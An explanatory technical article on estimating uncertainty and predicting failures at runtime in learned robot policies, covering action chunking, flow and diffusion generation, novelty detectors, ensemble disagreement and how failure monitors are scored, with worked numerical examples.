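# Uncertainty estimation and runtime failure prediction for visuomotor and diffusion robot policies

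## Learned robot policies, their failures, and how a monitor is scored

Runtime failure prediction means estimating whether a robot will fail at a task while it is carrying it out, based on what can be measured at that moment. The robots covered here run visuomotor policies, which are neural networks that map camera images and the robot's own state, such as its joint angles, to motor commands. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large visuomotor policy that also takes a written instruction. These networks output a command for any image, even one of a scene their training did not cover, without indicating how good the command is. Researchers therefore run a second program alongside the policy, called a runtime monitor, which computes a warning signal and may raise an alarm. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, argues that more training data will not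 remove the need for a monitor, because everyday environments will eventually produce situations that lead to errors. It is still unclear how often the warning comes early enough before a failure to be useful.

### Behavior cloning and action chunks

Most of these policies are trained by behavior cloning. People demonstrate a task, usually by steering the robot remotely, and training adjusts the network until it reproduces their actions. Given recorded pairs of an observation $o_t$ and an action $a_t$, training chooses the policy $\pi$ to maximize $\sum \log \pi(a_t \mid o_t)$, which doesn't include a term for success at the task.

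Current policies usually predict an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions, and the robot carries out the first part of it before the policy plans again. The number of actions carried out is the execution horizon. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) uses chunks of 16 actions and an execution horizon of 8 in PushT, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. The agent therefore discards half of every plan. During the 8 actions it carries out, new camera images don't affect its motion, and a monitor that reads the policy's outputs gets new ones only once per plan.

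Chunking substantially raises success rates despite this loss of attention. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) compared chunked and single-step policies on simulated manipulation. With chunking, success rose from 68.9 to 89.2 percent across the 90 tasks of the Libero-90 benchmark, and from 28.0 to 75.2 percent on a precise tool-hanging task. A drawer-opening task shows one cause. The human demonstrators pause at the handle for several steps before they pull, and the scene hardly changes during the pause, so a single-step policy that receives only the current image can learn no more than a mixture of "wait" and "move", while a chunked policy can output the whole pause in one chunk.

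Another cause is compounding error. A small mistake takes the robot to a state slightly unlike any in the demonstrations, where the next prediction is likely to be worse. Lazzati and colleagues construct a case with smooth, deterministic dynamics in which a single-step policy with error $\epsilon$ per step loses reward on the order of $2^T\epsilon$ over $T$ steps. If a chunked policy fits the demonstrator to within $\epsilon$ over the whole chunk and the robot executes $k$ actions per plan, the loss is at most on the order of $(k+1)^{T/k}\epsilon$. For 40 steps and $k = 10$, the growth factors are about a trillion and about 15,000. These are worst cases, and growth is closer to $T^2$ where commands are absolute positions. The chunked policy's bound also holds for a policy that replans at every step but uses an observation $k$ steps old. On this account, the gain comes from relying on earlier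 observations, which have drifted less, rather than from making fewer decisions. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) instead emphasizes the stability of the resulting control loop.

Compounding error makes monitoring somewhat easier, because a failure that develops through accumulated drift produces detectable signs along the way, whereas one that begins with a single bad grasp may produce none.

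### How noise becomes an action chunk

Diffusion policies and flow policies generate a chunk by starting from random numbers and reshaping them over several steps. A flow policy learns a velocity field $v$, a function that says how to move a noisy chunk at each generation step. In training, the algorithm blends a demonstrated chunk $x_1$ with noise $x_0$ to get $x_s = (1-s)x_0 + s x_1$, where $s$ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (clean action), and fits the network to the direction $x_1 - x_0$. The network sees only the blend, the value of $s$ and the observation, so it learns the average direction of all the pairs that could have produced that blend. To generate a new chunk, the policy draws noise and repeats the update that Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, write as

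$$x_{s+\delta} = x_s + \delta \, v(x_s, s, o).$$

Take a chunk reduced to one number, the sideways movement of a gripper in centimetres. An obstacle stands straight ahead, and the demonstrators passed it equally often at −3 (left) and +3 (right). The noise has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the policy takes four steps of $\delta = 0.25$. A perfectly trained network would return $v = (m - x)/(1 - s)$, where $m$ is the average of −3 and +3, weighted by how likely each is to lie behind the present value. Suppose the noise comes out at 0.50:

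| $s$ | Current value $x$ | Expected end point $m$ | Velocity $v$ | Value after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.00 | −0.50 | 0.38 |
| 0.25 | 0.38 | 1.39 | 1.35 | 0.71 |
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 3.00 | 4.57 | 1.86 |
| 0.75 | 1.86 | 3.00 | 4.58 | 3.00 |

At the start both sides are equally likely and the value drifts toward the middle. By the halfway point the right-hand action has almost all the weight. Noise of −0.50 would have followed the mirror-image path and ended at −3.

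A diffusion policy works similarly. Its network learns to predict the noise added to a chunk, and generation removes some of the predicted noise at each step, usually adding a little fresh noise. Römer, Kobras and colleagues used 100 steps per chunk for their diffusion policies and 16 for their flow policies.

### Several right answers

The obstacle example shows multimodality, which means that several distinct actions are good in the same situation. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez et al., 2026) defines it as the demonstrated actions for one observation falling into separate sets with a gap between them. A network trained with squared error to predict a single action learns the mean of the demonstrated actions, which in the obstacle example is 0 and leads straight into the obstacle. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the example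 of a cup that people grasp by the handle or by the rim, where a grasp halfway between can miss both.

A common reason for using diffusion and flow policies, that they can represent multimodal actions, has less support than its popularity suggests. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman et al., 2025) compared generative and regression policies on 28 benchmarks and attributed the generative policies' advantage mainly to two training ingredients, injected noise and supervised step-by-step computation. Datres and colleagues found little multimodality in standard simulation benchmarks, where plain regression stayed competitive.

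Trained policies may also lose the variety in their demonstrators' behavior. Standard datasets pair each exact observation with one action, since no two camera histories repeat, and a large network can memorize the pairs. Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies*, using a synthetic task with four valid modes and datasets of 1,000 pairs. When each observation had one action, all of the policy's valid samples fell in a single mode. The policy covered the four modes evenly when each observation had 100 actions. The one-action policy also recovered the modes once the dataset reached 100,000 pairs, so the collapse is caused by sparse data, but robot datasets are usually sparse.

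Both problems affect any uncertainty estimate based on a policy's samples. The samples may scatter widely because there are two good routes around an obstacle. If ten samples are nearly identical, the situation may be clear, or the policy may be repeating an action it memorized from a different situation.

### Unfamiliar, uncertain, failing, about to fail

Papers on monitoring slide easily between four conditions that come apart in practice.

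An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it is unlike the data on which the policy was trained. The policy may still succeed on such an input. In one simulated task of Römer, Kobras and colleagues, a robot arm pushes two blocks into boxes of matching color. They altered the blocks and boxes in 300 of 400 test rollouts (a rollout is one attempt at a task, from start to success, failure or time limit). The policy succeeded in 57 percent of the altered scenes and 89 percent of the unaltered ones. A perfect detector of altered scenes would therefore have raised 300 alarms, about 171 of them on rollouts that succeeded. Policies can also fail in familiar scenes. On another task, PushT, 60 percent of the rollouts in the same team's test set failed with nothing altered.

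Uncertainty is a property of the policy at a given input. It may rise briefly in a successful rollout, for example where the demonstrators acted differently from one another, and it may stay low throughout a failure. Agia describes robots that stall in place or drift off while the policy's outputs remain consistent from one plan to the next.

A failure starts at the failure onset, when the error that will make the rollout fail begins. It passes the point of no return when the available responses can no longer save the rollout. In the block-pushing task, for example, a block sometimes falls off the table outside its box, and the robot cannot pick it up. An alarm at that moment is accurate but too late to save the task, though it might still prevent some pointless motion.

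A future failure is harder to detect than a present one, because the current image may show nothing wrong. Römer, Kobras and colleagues had a robot fold a rope into a pretzel, and in some trials they twisted the rope about its own axis beforehand. The twist became visible only after the robot had laid down one end and the rope sprang back. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) builds its monitor around the difference between present and future failures, with one component that judges the current scene and another that forecasts the result of the proposed actions.

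### Two kinds of uncertainty

Statisticians divide a model's uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty, which more training data would reduce, and aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from variation in the data itself and would remain. A monitor should mostly measure the epistemic kind. For example, if some demonstrators pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, the resulting uncertainty is aleatoric and should not trigger an alarm.

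The usual way to separate them uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is: 0 bits for a certain outcome, 1 bit for a fair coin. Let $\theta$ stand for the network's weights. The data $\mathcal{D}$ leave many settings of $\theta$ plausible, and averaging their predictions gives an overall distribution for the action $a$. Its entropy splits exactly in two:

$$\underbrace{H[p(a \mid o, \mathcal{D})]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H[p(a \mid o, \theta)]\big]}_{\text{expected entropy (aleatoric)}} + \underbrace{I(a; \theta \mid o, \mathcal{D})}_{\text{mutual information (epistemic)}}$$

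Expected entropy is the average spread in the action that remains once a particular network is chosen. Mutual information is how much one would learn about the action by finding out which network is right. In practice, researchers approximate the set of all plausible networks with an ensemble, a handful of copies trained separately.

Suppose two copies of a policy choose between left and right. If each assigns 50 percent probability to either side, the total entropy is 1 bit, the expected entropy is 1 bit and the mutual information is 0, because both copies predict that either route is fine. If one copy is certain of left and the other of right, the expected entropy is 0 and the mutual information is 1 bit. The total entropy is still 1 bit, so it is not enough on its own to distinguish the two cases.

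Mutual information can underestimate epistemic uncertainty. If one copy of the model says 70–30 and another says 30–70, they favor opposite sides, yet the mutual information is only 0.12 bits. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, list this among the measure's known faults, and *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) questions in its subtitle whether the aleatoric and epistemic terms are appropriate measures. Gillis and Trappenberg also call the division a modeling convention, because the same variation can count as aleatoric for one choice of model and inputs and epistemic for another. For example, a rope's behavior looks random if the camera cannot show which way the rope is twisted, but a better sensor would make it predictable. For numerical outputs, the parallel rule is that total variance equals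 the average of the copies' variances plus the variance of their means.

Neither term is a probability of failure. A policy can have ample data on a task that needs millimetre precision and still miss.

### What a monitor does at each step

Nearly every runtime monitor works in four stages. It first computes a failure score $s_t$ from the current images, actions or network activations, where a higher score means that failure is more likely. It then aggregates recent scores, often by summing the last $w$ of them. If the result exceeds a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm, which triggers a response.

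The way a monitor combines scores across steps greatly affects whether and when it raises an alarm. Suppose it sums the last three scores and uses a threshold of 7. The sequence 1, 1, 4, 1, 1 never triggers an alarm, because the sum peaks at 6. The sequence 1, 2, 3, 3, 3 triggers one at the fourth score, though no single score reaches 4. Römer, Kobras and colleagues found that scores from single steps flagged most successful rollouts, while sums over the entire rollout gave warnings very late, largely because failed rollouts last longer.

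Thresholds usually come from successful rollouts alone, since failures are hard to collect on real hardware; the same team used 50 successes per simulated task and 10 per real one. Conformal prediction can turn such a set into a threshold with a known bound on false alarms. After an alarm, the robot may stop, call a human operator, switch to a safe fallback motion or replan. Agia notes that erratic motion needs a faster response than a stall because the robot may hit something. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) insist in *EgoOddball* that even if a score predicts failures well, only a controlled trial of the response can show that acting on it helps.

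### Measuring how good the alarms are

Evaluators run the policy many times, let each rollout finish, and check whether the monitor raised an alarm at any point. Let $P$ be the number of failed rollouts and $N$ the number of successful ones. $TP$ counts the failures with an alarm, and $TN$ the successes without one. The false-alarm rate is the share of successes with an alarm, $(N - TN)/N$. Balanced accuracy gives both groups equal weight:

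$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{P} + \frac{TN}{N}\right)$$

Detection time is the moment $t_i$ of the first alarm in a failed rollout, divided by the maximum rollout length $T$. Evaluators average it over detected failures only, so a monitor that catches just a few easy failures can post an excellent figure. Römer, Kobras and colleagues proposed timestep-wise accuracy (TWA) to combine the two concerns. It is balanced accuracy with one change: a detected failure earns a credit $c_i = 1 - t_i/T$, which shrinks as the alarm comes later, instead of a full 1. With the credits of all detected failures added up,

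$$\text{TWA} = \frac{c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_{TP}}{2P} + \frac{TN}{2N}.$$

In a hypothetical test of 100 rollouts, each limited to 50 steps, 20 rollouts fail. A monitor raises an alarm in 16 of these failures, at step 10 in 8 of them and at step 30 in the other 8. It also raises an alarm in 8 of the 80 successes.

- The false-alarm rate is 8/80, or 10 percent.
- Balanced accuracy is ½(16/20 + 72/80) = 0.85.
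- Mean detection time is 0.4, halfway between 10/50 and 30/50.
- The detected failures earn 8 × 0.8 + 8 × 0.4 = 9.6 points, so TWA is ½(9.6/20 + 72/80) = 0.69.

Balanced accuracy is a better choice than plain accuracy because a monitor that never raises an alarm would be right on 80 percent of these rollouts, yet its balanced accuracy would be 0.5. That monitor also scores 0.5 on TWA, as does one that flags every rollout at the first step.

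TWA is also flawed because it counts time from the start of the rollout, not from the onset of failure. An alarm at step 30 earns the same credit whether the robot dropped the object at step 15 or step 45, although it predicted the failure only in the second case. Rollout length also distorts all of these measures, because successful rollouts end early and failed ones tend to run to the time limit.

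AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, evaluates a monitor without requiring a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failure has a higher score than a randomly chosen success, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 1 means every failure scores higher than every success. AUROC requires a single score per rollout, often the highest reached, and does not measure when that score occurred.

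None of these figures depends on how common failures are, and an operator's experience depends on it heavily. In the example, 8 of the 24 alarms were false, one in three. Keep the monitor exactly as it is, catching 80 percent of failures with a 10 percent false-alarm rate, and let the policy improve:

| Share of rollouts that fail | True alarms per 1,000 rollouts | False alarms per 1,000 rollouts | Share of alarms that are false |
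|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 160 | 80 | 33% |
| 5% | 40 | 95 | 70% |
| 1% | 8 | 99 | 93% |

Failure rates in published test sets match or exceed the highest rate in this table, because researchers alter the scenes to provoke failures. Averaged over five tasks, the monitor of Römer, Kobras and colleagues caught 91 percent of failures and raised no alarm on 65 percent of successes, a balanced accuracy of 0.78. If a policy failed once in a hundred attempts, a monitor with those rates would raise about 9 true alarms and 347 false ones per 1,000 rollouts. For half of the alarms to be real at that failure rate, the monitor would have to flag less than 1 percent of successes instead of 35 percent.

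## Detecting unfamiliar camera images and robot states

The most direct failure score measures how far the current observation is from those in the policy's training data. It requires no examples of failure, and most versions don't use the policy's output, so the monitor doesn't have to sample extra actions. The approach works to the extent that the policy fails in unfamiliar scenes and succeeds in familiar ones.

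### Embeddings instead of pixels

Comparing images pixel by pixel works badly. A shadow moving across the table may not affect the task even though it changes thousands of pixels, whereas a nut sitting crookedly on its peg changes few pixels but determines whether the task succeeds. Most monitors therefore compare embeddings, the lists of numbers into which the policy's image encoder compresses observations and which the rest of the network turns into actions. In the PushT task of Römer, Kobras and colleagues, the encoder reduces an image of 786,432 numbers to an embedding of 64.

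The same team ran one detector on both and found that embeddings worked much better. They give two reasons. The encoder learns together with the policy, so it tends to drop details that are irrelevant to the actions. A detector that reuses the encoder also has less to learn, so a small set of successful rollouts is enough to train it.

However, the encoder may drop too much, and the detector can't recover what it left out. The encoder learned what to keep from the demonstrations, so if none of them included a glass at the edge of the table, training didn't require it to represent one. Even when the visual information is there, a detector may not use it. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) noticed that their learned scores sometimes relied more on simple facts about the robot, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the camera images.

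### Distances to the training data

PCA-kmeans summarizes the training embeddings by a few dozen typical points. Principal component analysis (PCA) first keeps only the directions in which the embeddings vary most. The k-means algorithm then groups them into clusters and stores each cluster's center $c_k$. At runtime the monitor projects the new embedding $z$ in the same way, written $P(z)$, and takes the distance to the nearest center:

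$$s = \min_k \lVert P(z) - c_k \rVert_2$$

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced the detector in *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* to decide when a robot in a fleet should call a person. They applied it to embeddings from a separate network that predicts future images, and loosened the threshold on tasks the robots had become good at. Xu and colleagues applied it to the policy's own embeddings instead, with 64 centers.

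Plain distance treats every direction alike, although embeddings vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this using the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the training embeddings:

$$s = (z - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu)$$

Suppose the embeddings have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another. A shift of 5 scores 0.25 in the first direction and 25 in the second. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) applies this distance to the last-layer features of VLAs.

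The formula treats the training data as one cloud around a mean. A policy trained on several tasks may produce several clouds, with the mean in the empty space between them. Averaging the distance to the $k$ nearest training embeddings avoids this problem. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) includes this average and the two distances above in its comparison of VLA monitors. It fits them to both failed and successful rollouts, so its versions measure more than novelty.

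### Random network distillation

Random network distillation replaces distance with a prediction error. A target network $g$ starts with random weights and never changes. A second network, the predictor $f_\theta$, learns to reproduce the target's outputs on familiar data, and the score is the remaining error:

$$s = \lVert f_\theta(z) - g(z) \rVert_2$$

The target's outputs have no meaning. They are useful only because training makes the predictor match them where there is data, while the two networks can still differ elsewhere. For example, suppose the embedding is a single number $z$, the target computes $|z|$, and all training data lie between 1 and 3. A simple predictor that learns $f(z) = z$ fits this data perfectly. At $z = -2$, the target gives 2 and the predictor gives −2, so the score is 4. At $z = 10$, both give 10 and the score is 0, even though 10 is also far from the data. Real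 targets have many outputs, so accidental agreement on all of them is much less likely.

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) introduced the method as a way to reward game-playing agents for reaching new situations, and also tested it on handwritten digits. The predictor trained on zeros and one other digit, and its error on new images of that digit fell as the training set included more examples of it. The paper also raises the objection that a powerful enough training procedure could find a predictor that copies the target on every input, which would make the score zero everywhere.

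Römer, Kobras and colleagues give the predictor six layers and the target four, so that the predictor can fit the familiar data well. Xu and colleagues also feed both networks the planned action chunk, so the score can rise when the policy plans an odd action in a familiar scene.

### Running a flow backward

Xu and colleagues also devised a detector of their own, logpZO. It trains a flow as a flow policy does, but from observations $O$ at $s = 0$ to noise $Z$ at $s = 1$, so the network $f(O_s, s)$ learns the direction $Z - O$ from blends $O_s$ of the two. At runtime the monitor starts from the new observation, follows the flow to an estimated noise vector $\hat{Z}$, and uses its squared length as the score:

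$$s_{\text{logpZO}} = \lVert \hat{Z} \rVert_2^2$$

If familiar observations were single numbers with mean 10 and standard deviation 2, a perfect flow would map $O$ to $(O - 10)/2$. An observation of 12 would become 1 and score 1, and an observation of 18 would become 4 and score 16. A score based on the probability density of the observation itself, called lopO, performed worse. The same flow can supply this density, but calculating it requires a quantity that is hard to estimate in high dimensions.

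The algorithm in the paper's appendix takes a single step, $\hat{Z} = O + f(O, 0)$, which changes what the score measures. At $s = 0$ the network's input is the observation with no noise mixed in. If training draws the noise independently, the best prediction of $Z - O$ is its average, $-O$. A perfectly trained network would then give $\hat{Z} = 0$ for every familiar observation, rather than a typical noise vector. The score therefore measures how far the network's output is from $-O$, so one-step logpZO works much like random network distillation, with $-O$ as the target instead of the output of a random network.

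### A diffusion policy's own training loss

Lee, Kang and Kuo (2024), in *Diff-DAgger*, score the observation and the planned action together, using the loss on which the policy trained, its squared error in predicting the noise added to a chunk. At runtime the monitor treats the policy's newly generated chunk $a$ as if it were a demonstration. It adds fresh noise $\epsilon$ at random levels $t$ and averages the error. For a network $\epsilon_\theta$ that predicts the noise, the score is

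$$s(o, a) = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon, t} \big\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta\big(\sqrt{\alpha_t}\, a + \sqrt{1 - \alpha_t}\, \epsilon,\; o,\; t\big) \big\rVert^2,$$

where $\alpha_t$ sets how much of the chunk survives at level $t$. Lee and colleagues average over 512 noise samples. The robot asks a human for help when the score exceeds a high quantile of the training data's losses, usually the 99th percentile, for one or two steps in a row.

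This score should still work when the demonstrations are multimodal. At a fork, a chunk that goes either left or right resembles the demonstrations that went the same way, so its loss is low. In a simulated pushing task where two experts taught the policy to rotate a block in opposite directions, the score flagged every failure but also 48 percent of successes, for a balanced accuracy of 0.76. Across all four simulated test settings, its balanced accuracy ranged from 0.75 to 0.88, compared with 0.25 to 0.60 for the disagreement among five separately trained policies.

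In one episode, a robot was plugging in a charger. The monitor raised an alarm at 9.1 seconds, just after the charger slipped in the gripper, when the expert could still complete the task. A rival method raised an alarm at 14.7 seconds, after the robot had dropped the charger.

Römer, Kobras and colleagues think the score doesn't directly apply to flow policies. Seligmann and colleagues did run a version of it on two flow-based VLAs, but it was too slow for real-time control.

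### What FAIL-Detect found

FAIL-Detect, a framework by Xu and colleagues, provides the broadest comparison of these scores. It uses no failure data. The first stage learns or computes a score from successful demonstrations, and the second applies conformal prediction to successful rollouts to set a threshold with a target false-alarm rate of 5 percent.

The team compared nine scores: logpZO, lopO, random network distillation, PCA-kmeans, two networks that estimate their own uncertainty, the curvature of a flow, the smoothness of the planned motion, and STAC, which compares successive action plans. The simulated tasks were placing a square nut on a peg, moving a can, handing a hammer from one arm to another, and assembling a frame to hang a tool. To create unfamiliar conditions in simulation, the team raised the camera by 10 cm partway through a rollout. On a real two-armed robot, the tasks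 were folding a red towel and cleaning up a spill. The unfamiliar conditions for these tasks included a crumpled towel with a blue spatula beside it, and a green cleaning towel where the training data had only white and gray ones.

Picking the best score for each task gave an average balanced accuracy of about 0.76 in simulation and 0.74 on the real robot. This requires knowing the results, so an operator who had to choose one score beforehand would probably do worse. The most consistent score was logpZO, which ranked among the top three in 11 of 16 simulated comparisons, compared with 10 for random network distillation, 9 for STAC and 3 for PCA-kmeans. It took about 0.04 seconds per step, while STAC took 1.45 because it sampled 256 action chunks at each step.

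The alarms often coincided with visible errors. In the peg task, the logpZO score jumped as the nut slipped from the gripper, and in the handover task, it jumped as the arms dropped the hammer. Xu and colleagues rightly take this as evidence that the score tracks physical events, but in these examples the monitor detected failures in progress rather than predicting them.

### Unfamiliar scenes that the policy can handle

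Treating novelty as a sign of failure caused false alarms on the real robot. When thresholds were set using only successful rollouts from the familiar setting, most of the scores flagged nearly all rollouts in some of the changed scenes, including the successful ones. Yet the flow policy cleaned up the spill with the green towel in 76 percent of 50 attempts. Xu and colleagues observe that successes in changed scenes were often slow or jerky, and suggest that some should perhaps count as failures. Setting separate thresholds for each scene helped, but this requires successful rollouts from the new scene, which aren't available when a change is unexpected.

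Römer, Kobras and colleagues tested the premise more directly by sorting rollouts by whether the scene was familiar or altered and whether the rollout succeeded or failed. A good failure score should be higher for failures in familiar scenes than for successes in altered ones, whereas a pure novelty score would show the reverse. Random network distillation gave these failures clearly higher scores on average, with a larger gap than either PCA-kmeans or logpZO.

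The gap in average scores did not carry over neatly to alarms. Averaged over the five tasks, the three detectors performed as follows:

| Detector | Failures flagged | Successes flagged | Balanced accuracy | Mean detection time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA-kmeans | 99% | 76% | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| logpZO | 55% | 16% | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Random network distillation | 89% | 55% | 0.67 | 0.18 |

PCA-kmeans raises the earliest alarms because it tends to flag almost every rollout. In a task where a mobile robot pushes a chair under a table from new starting positions, it flagged every rollout at the first step, though the policy succeeded in about two thirds of them. But in block stacking it had the highest balanced accuracy of any monitor tested, 0.75, and in the familiar version of the peg task, Xu and colleagues found that it missed most failures. Its alarm rate depends heavily on the threshold and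 on how much the scene varies between rollouts.

A VLA is supposed to handle new instructions and objects, so novelty is even weaker evidence of failure. *SAFE* (2025) makes this argument and adapts the detectors to the internal features of several VLAs. The AUROC values below are averages over four pairings of a VLA with a simulated benchmark. The detectors had access to rollouts from only some of the tasks.

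| Detector | Tasks with rollouts | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Nearest neighbors (cosine distance) | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| PCA-kmeans | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Random network distillation | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| logpZO | 0.80 | 0.71 |

Every detector lost accuracy on new tasks. In one pairing the Mahalanobis distance fell from 0.88 to 0.53, close to chance.

### Filtering out harmless anomalies

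One remedy is to keep the novelty detector and check its alarms. Römer, Kobras and colleagues also require high uncertainty in the policy's actions. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) instead uses a vision-language model to judge whether the anomaly matters. Its system, FIDeL, works independently of the policy and uses a general-purpose image encoder.

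FIDeL divides each demonstration image into patches and stores the mean and standard deviation of every patch's features at each time step. When a new image arrives, it looks for the cheapest way to match the image's patches to the stored ones, a calculation known as optimal transport:

$$s = \min_t \min_\gamma \sum_{p, q} \gamma_{pq}\, c_t(p, q)$$

Here $c_t(p, q)$ is the distance between stored patch $p$ at time $t$ and new patch $q$, scaled by the usual variation, and $\gamma_{pq}$ is the share of one patch matched to the other. Taking the minimum over $t$ lets the robot work faster or slower than the demonstrators without raising the score. If enough patches exceed their thresholds, the vision-language model receives a task description, the best-matching demonstration image, the current image, and a heatmap of the suspicious regions. It then classifies the anomaly as harmless or a failure.

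To test FIDeL, Rolland and colleagues recorded BotFails, a dataset of ten household and industrial tasks that a person performed by controlling a robot remotely. Its anomalies include harmless ones, such as someone walking past in the background, and real failures, such as a spilled cup. They also recorded a robot soldering under a learned policy. Before any filtering, FIDeL's score distinguished anomalous images from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.71 on BotFails and 0.87 on soldering, compared with 0.65 and 0.83 for logpZO.

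When the researchers then counted harmless anomalies as normal, the share of normal images that the unfiltered detector left unflagged fell by 23 percent on the soldering task. With the filter, FIDeL flagged 85.8 percent of failure images and left 74.8 percent of the other images unflagged. The filter also rejected a few genuine failures.

These rates are per image. A monitor that wrongly flags a quarter of normal images could raise at least one false alarm in a much larger share of successful rollouts, depending on how the errors cluster in time. The filter relies on visible problems, such as a dropped soldering iron, so it can remove false alarms but doesn't make true alarms earlier. The vision-language model is also slow, which limits how many alarms it can check.

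### Failures in familiar scenes

Filtering a novelty detector's alarms cannot recover failures that the detector missed. When a gripper closes a few millimetres off target, the image may look almost identical to one of a successful grasp, in which case the novelty score rises only after the object falls. The detector can miss sequence errors entirely, because if a robot presses the right buttons in the wrong order, each image may still match some moment in the demonstrations. Rolland and colleagues list such cases among FIDeL's limitations.

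The three novelty detectors performed poorly on PushT, where nearly half of the failures in the test set of Römer, Kobras and colleagues occurred in unaltered scenes. Some rollouts ended with the block partly covering the target but turned the wrong way, which looks similar to the view shortly before a success. The detectors had balanced accuracies of 0.55 to 0.58, barely above chance, and logpZO caught 17 percent of the failures. Two scores computed from the policy's sampled actions each had a balanced accuracy of 0.71 on the same rollouts.

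## Disagreement among several behavior-cloned policies

An unusual observation causes trouble only if the policy has not learned how to act on it. One way to check is to train several copies of the policy on the same demonstrations and compare their actions. Agreement suggests that the demonstrations were enough to show how to act, even if the scene looks new, while wide disagreement suggests that they were not. This method predates diffusion policies and is simplest for policies that output one action per observation.

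### Training and comparing the copies

A deep ensemble is a set of $K$ copies of a network, often five or ten. Each copy starts from different random weights and often trains on its own bootstrap sample. This sample has as many observation–action pairs as the full dataset, but the algorithm draws them with replacement, so some pairs appear several times and others not at all. At runtime, every copy processes the same observation. If copy $k$ outputs an action with components $a_{k,1}, \dots, a_{k,d}$, and $\bar{a}_j$ is the mean of component $j$, the failure score is the variance across copies, averaged over the components:

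$$s = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} (a_{k,j} - \bar{a}_j)^2$$

Suppose five copies each propose a sideways and a forward movement of a gripper, in centimetres:

| Copy | Familiar state | Unfamiliar state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2.0, 0.5) | (4.0, 0.5) |
| 2 | (2.1, 0.4) | (1.0, 1.5) |
| 3 | (1.9, 0.5) | (2.0, −0.5) |
| 4 | (2.0, 0.6) | (0.0, 2.5) |
| 5 | (2.0, 0.5) | (3.0, −1.5) |
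| Mean action | (2.0, 0.5) | (2.0, 0.5) |
| Score | 0.004 | 2.0 |

A robot that carries out the mean action would move identically in both states, but the score is 500 times higher in the unfamiliar one.

The policies agree near the demonstrations because they are all trained to match the same recorded actions. Farther away, each policy's output depends on its starting weights and the sample of demonstrations it was trained on. Brantley, Sun and Henaff (2020), in *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning*, consider a case with two possible actions. In a state that no demonstrator visited, every probability of choosing the first action is equally plausible, so the policies' probabilities have a variance of 1/12, or about 0.083. On the same assumptions, ten demonstrations of one action in that state would lower the variance to about 0.006.

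An ensemble multiplies training, storage and computation by the number of copies. This hardly matters for small networks, but a second copy of SmolVLA, a compact VLA, takes up 1.2 GB in *Coherent Moment Propagation* (Saavedra-Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2026). Monte Carlo dropout is a substitute that avoids the extra training and storage but not the extra computation. Dropout switches off a random subset of a network's units at each training step, originally to reduce overfitting. If the monitor leaves it on at runtime and runs the network several times on one observation, each run uses a different subset and acts as a slightly different copy.

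There is little evidence on how well dropout replaces an ensemble. In *EnsembleDAgger* (2018), Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer fitted a wavy curve to eight points and compared each method's uncertainty with that of a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data. The uncertainty of a ten-network ensemble looked more like the Gaussian process's than dropout's did, after training with an eighth as many passes through the data. Brantley and colleagues got good results with both methods, and *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (2021) used dropout for that reason.

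### When the copies agree and are wrong

A low disagreement score is reassuring only if the copies could have disagreed. If the cup stood to the left of the plate in every demonstration, all the copies may learn to reach left, and they will then agree on the wrong motion when the cup is on the right. Training each copy on a different bootstrap sample doesn't prevent this, because the cup is on the left in every sample.

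Shared features can have a similar effect. Copies of a large policy may share one pretrained image encoder to save memory, and if the encoder gives two scenes the same features, no copy can respond to the difference. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues saw a version of this problem in a VLA whose simulated copies differed only in the last layer. They made the written instructions for ten tabletop tasks progressively vaguer, but the uncertainty scores hardly changed. Most of the scores rose once they also fed the last layer the policy's embeddings of the images, instruction and robot state.

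The clearest example of false agreement comes from a world model rather than a policy. A world model is a network that predicts the result of an action. In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) trained three predictors on top of one frozen image encoder in PushT. Partway through a rollout, they made the floor slippery, so the block kept sliding after each push. The error in the predicted block position rose to 2.79 times its normal value, while disagreement among the predictors fell to 0.77 times its normal value. A disagreement threshold that flagged 5 percent of normal rollouts flagged only 2 percent of the slippery ones. A change in lighting, which had no effect on the physics, raised disagreement by 13 percent.

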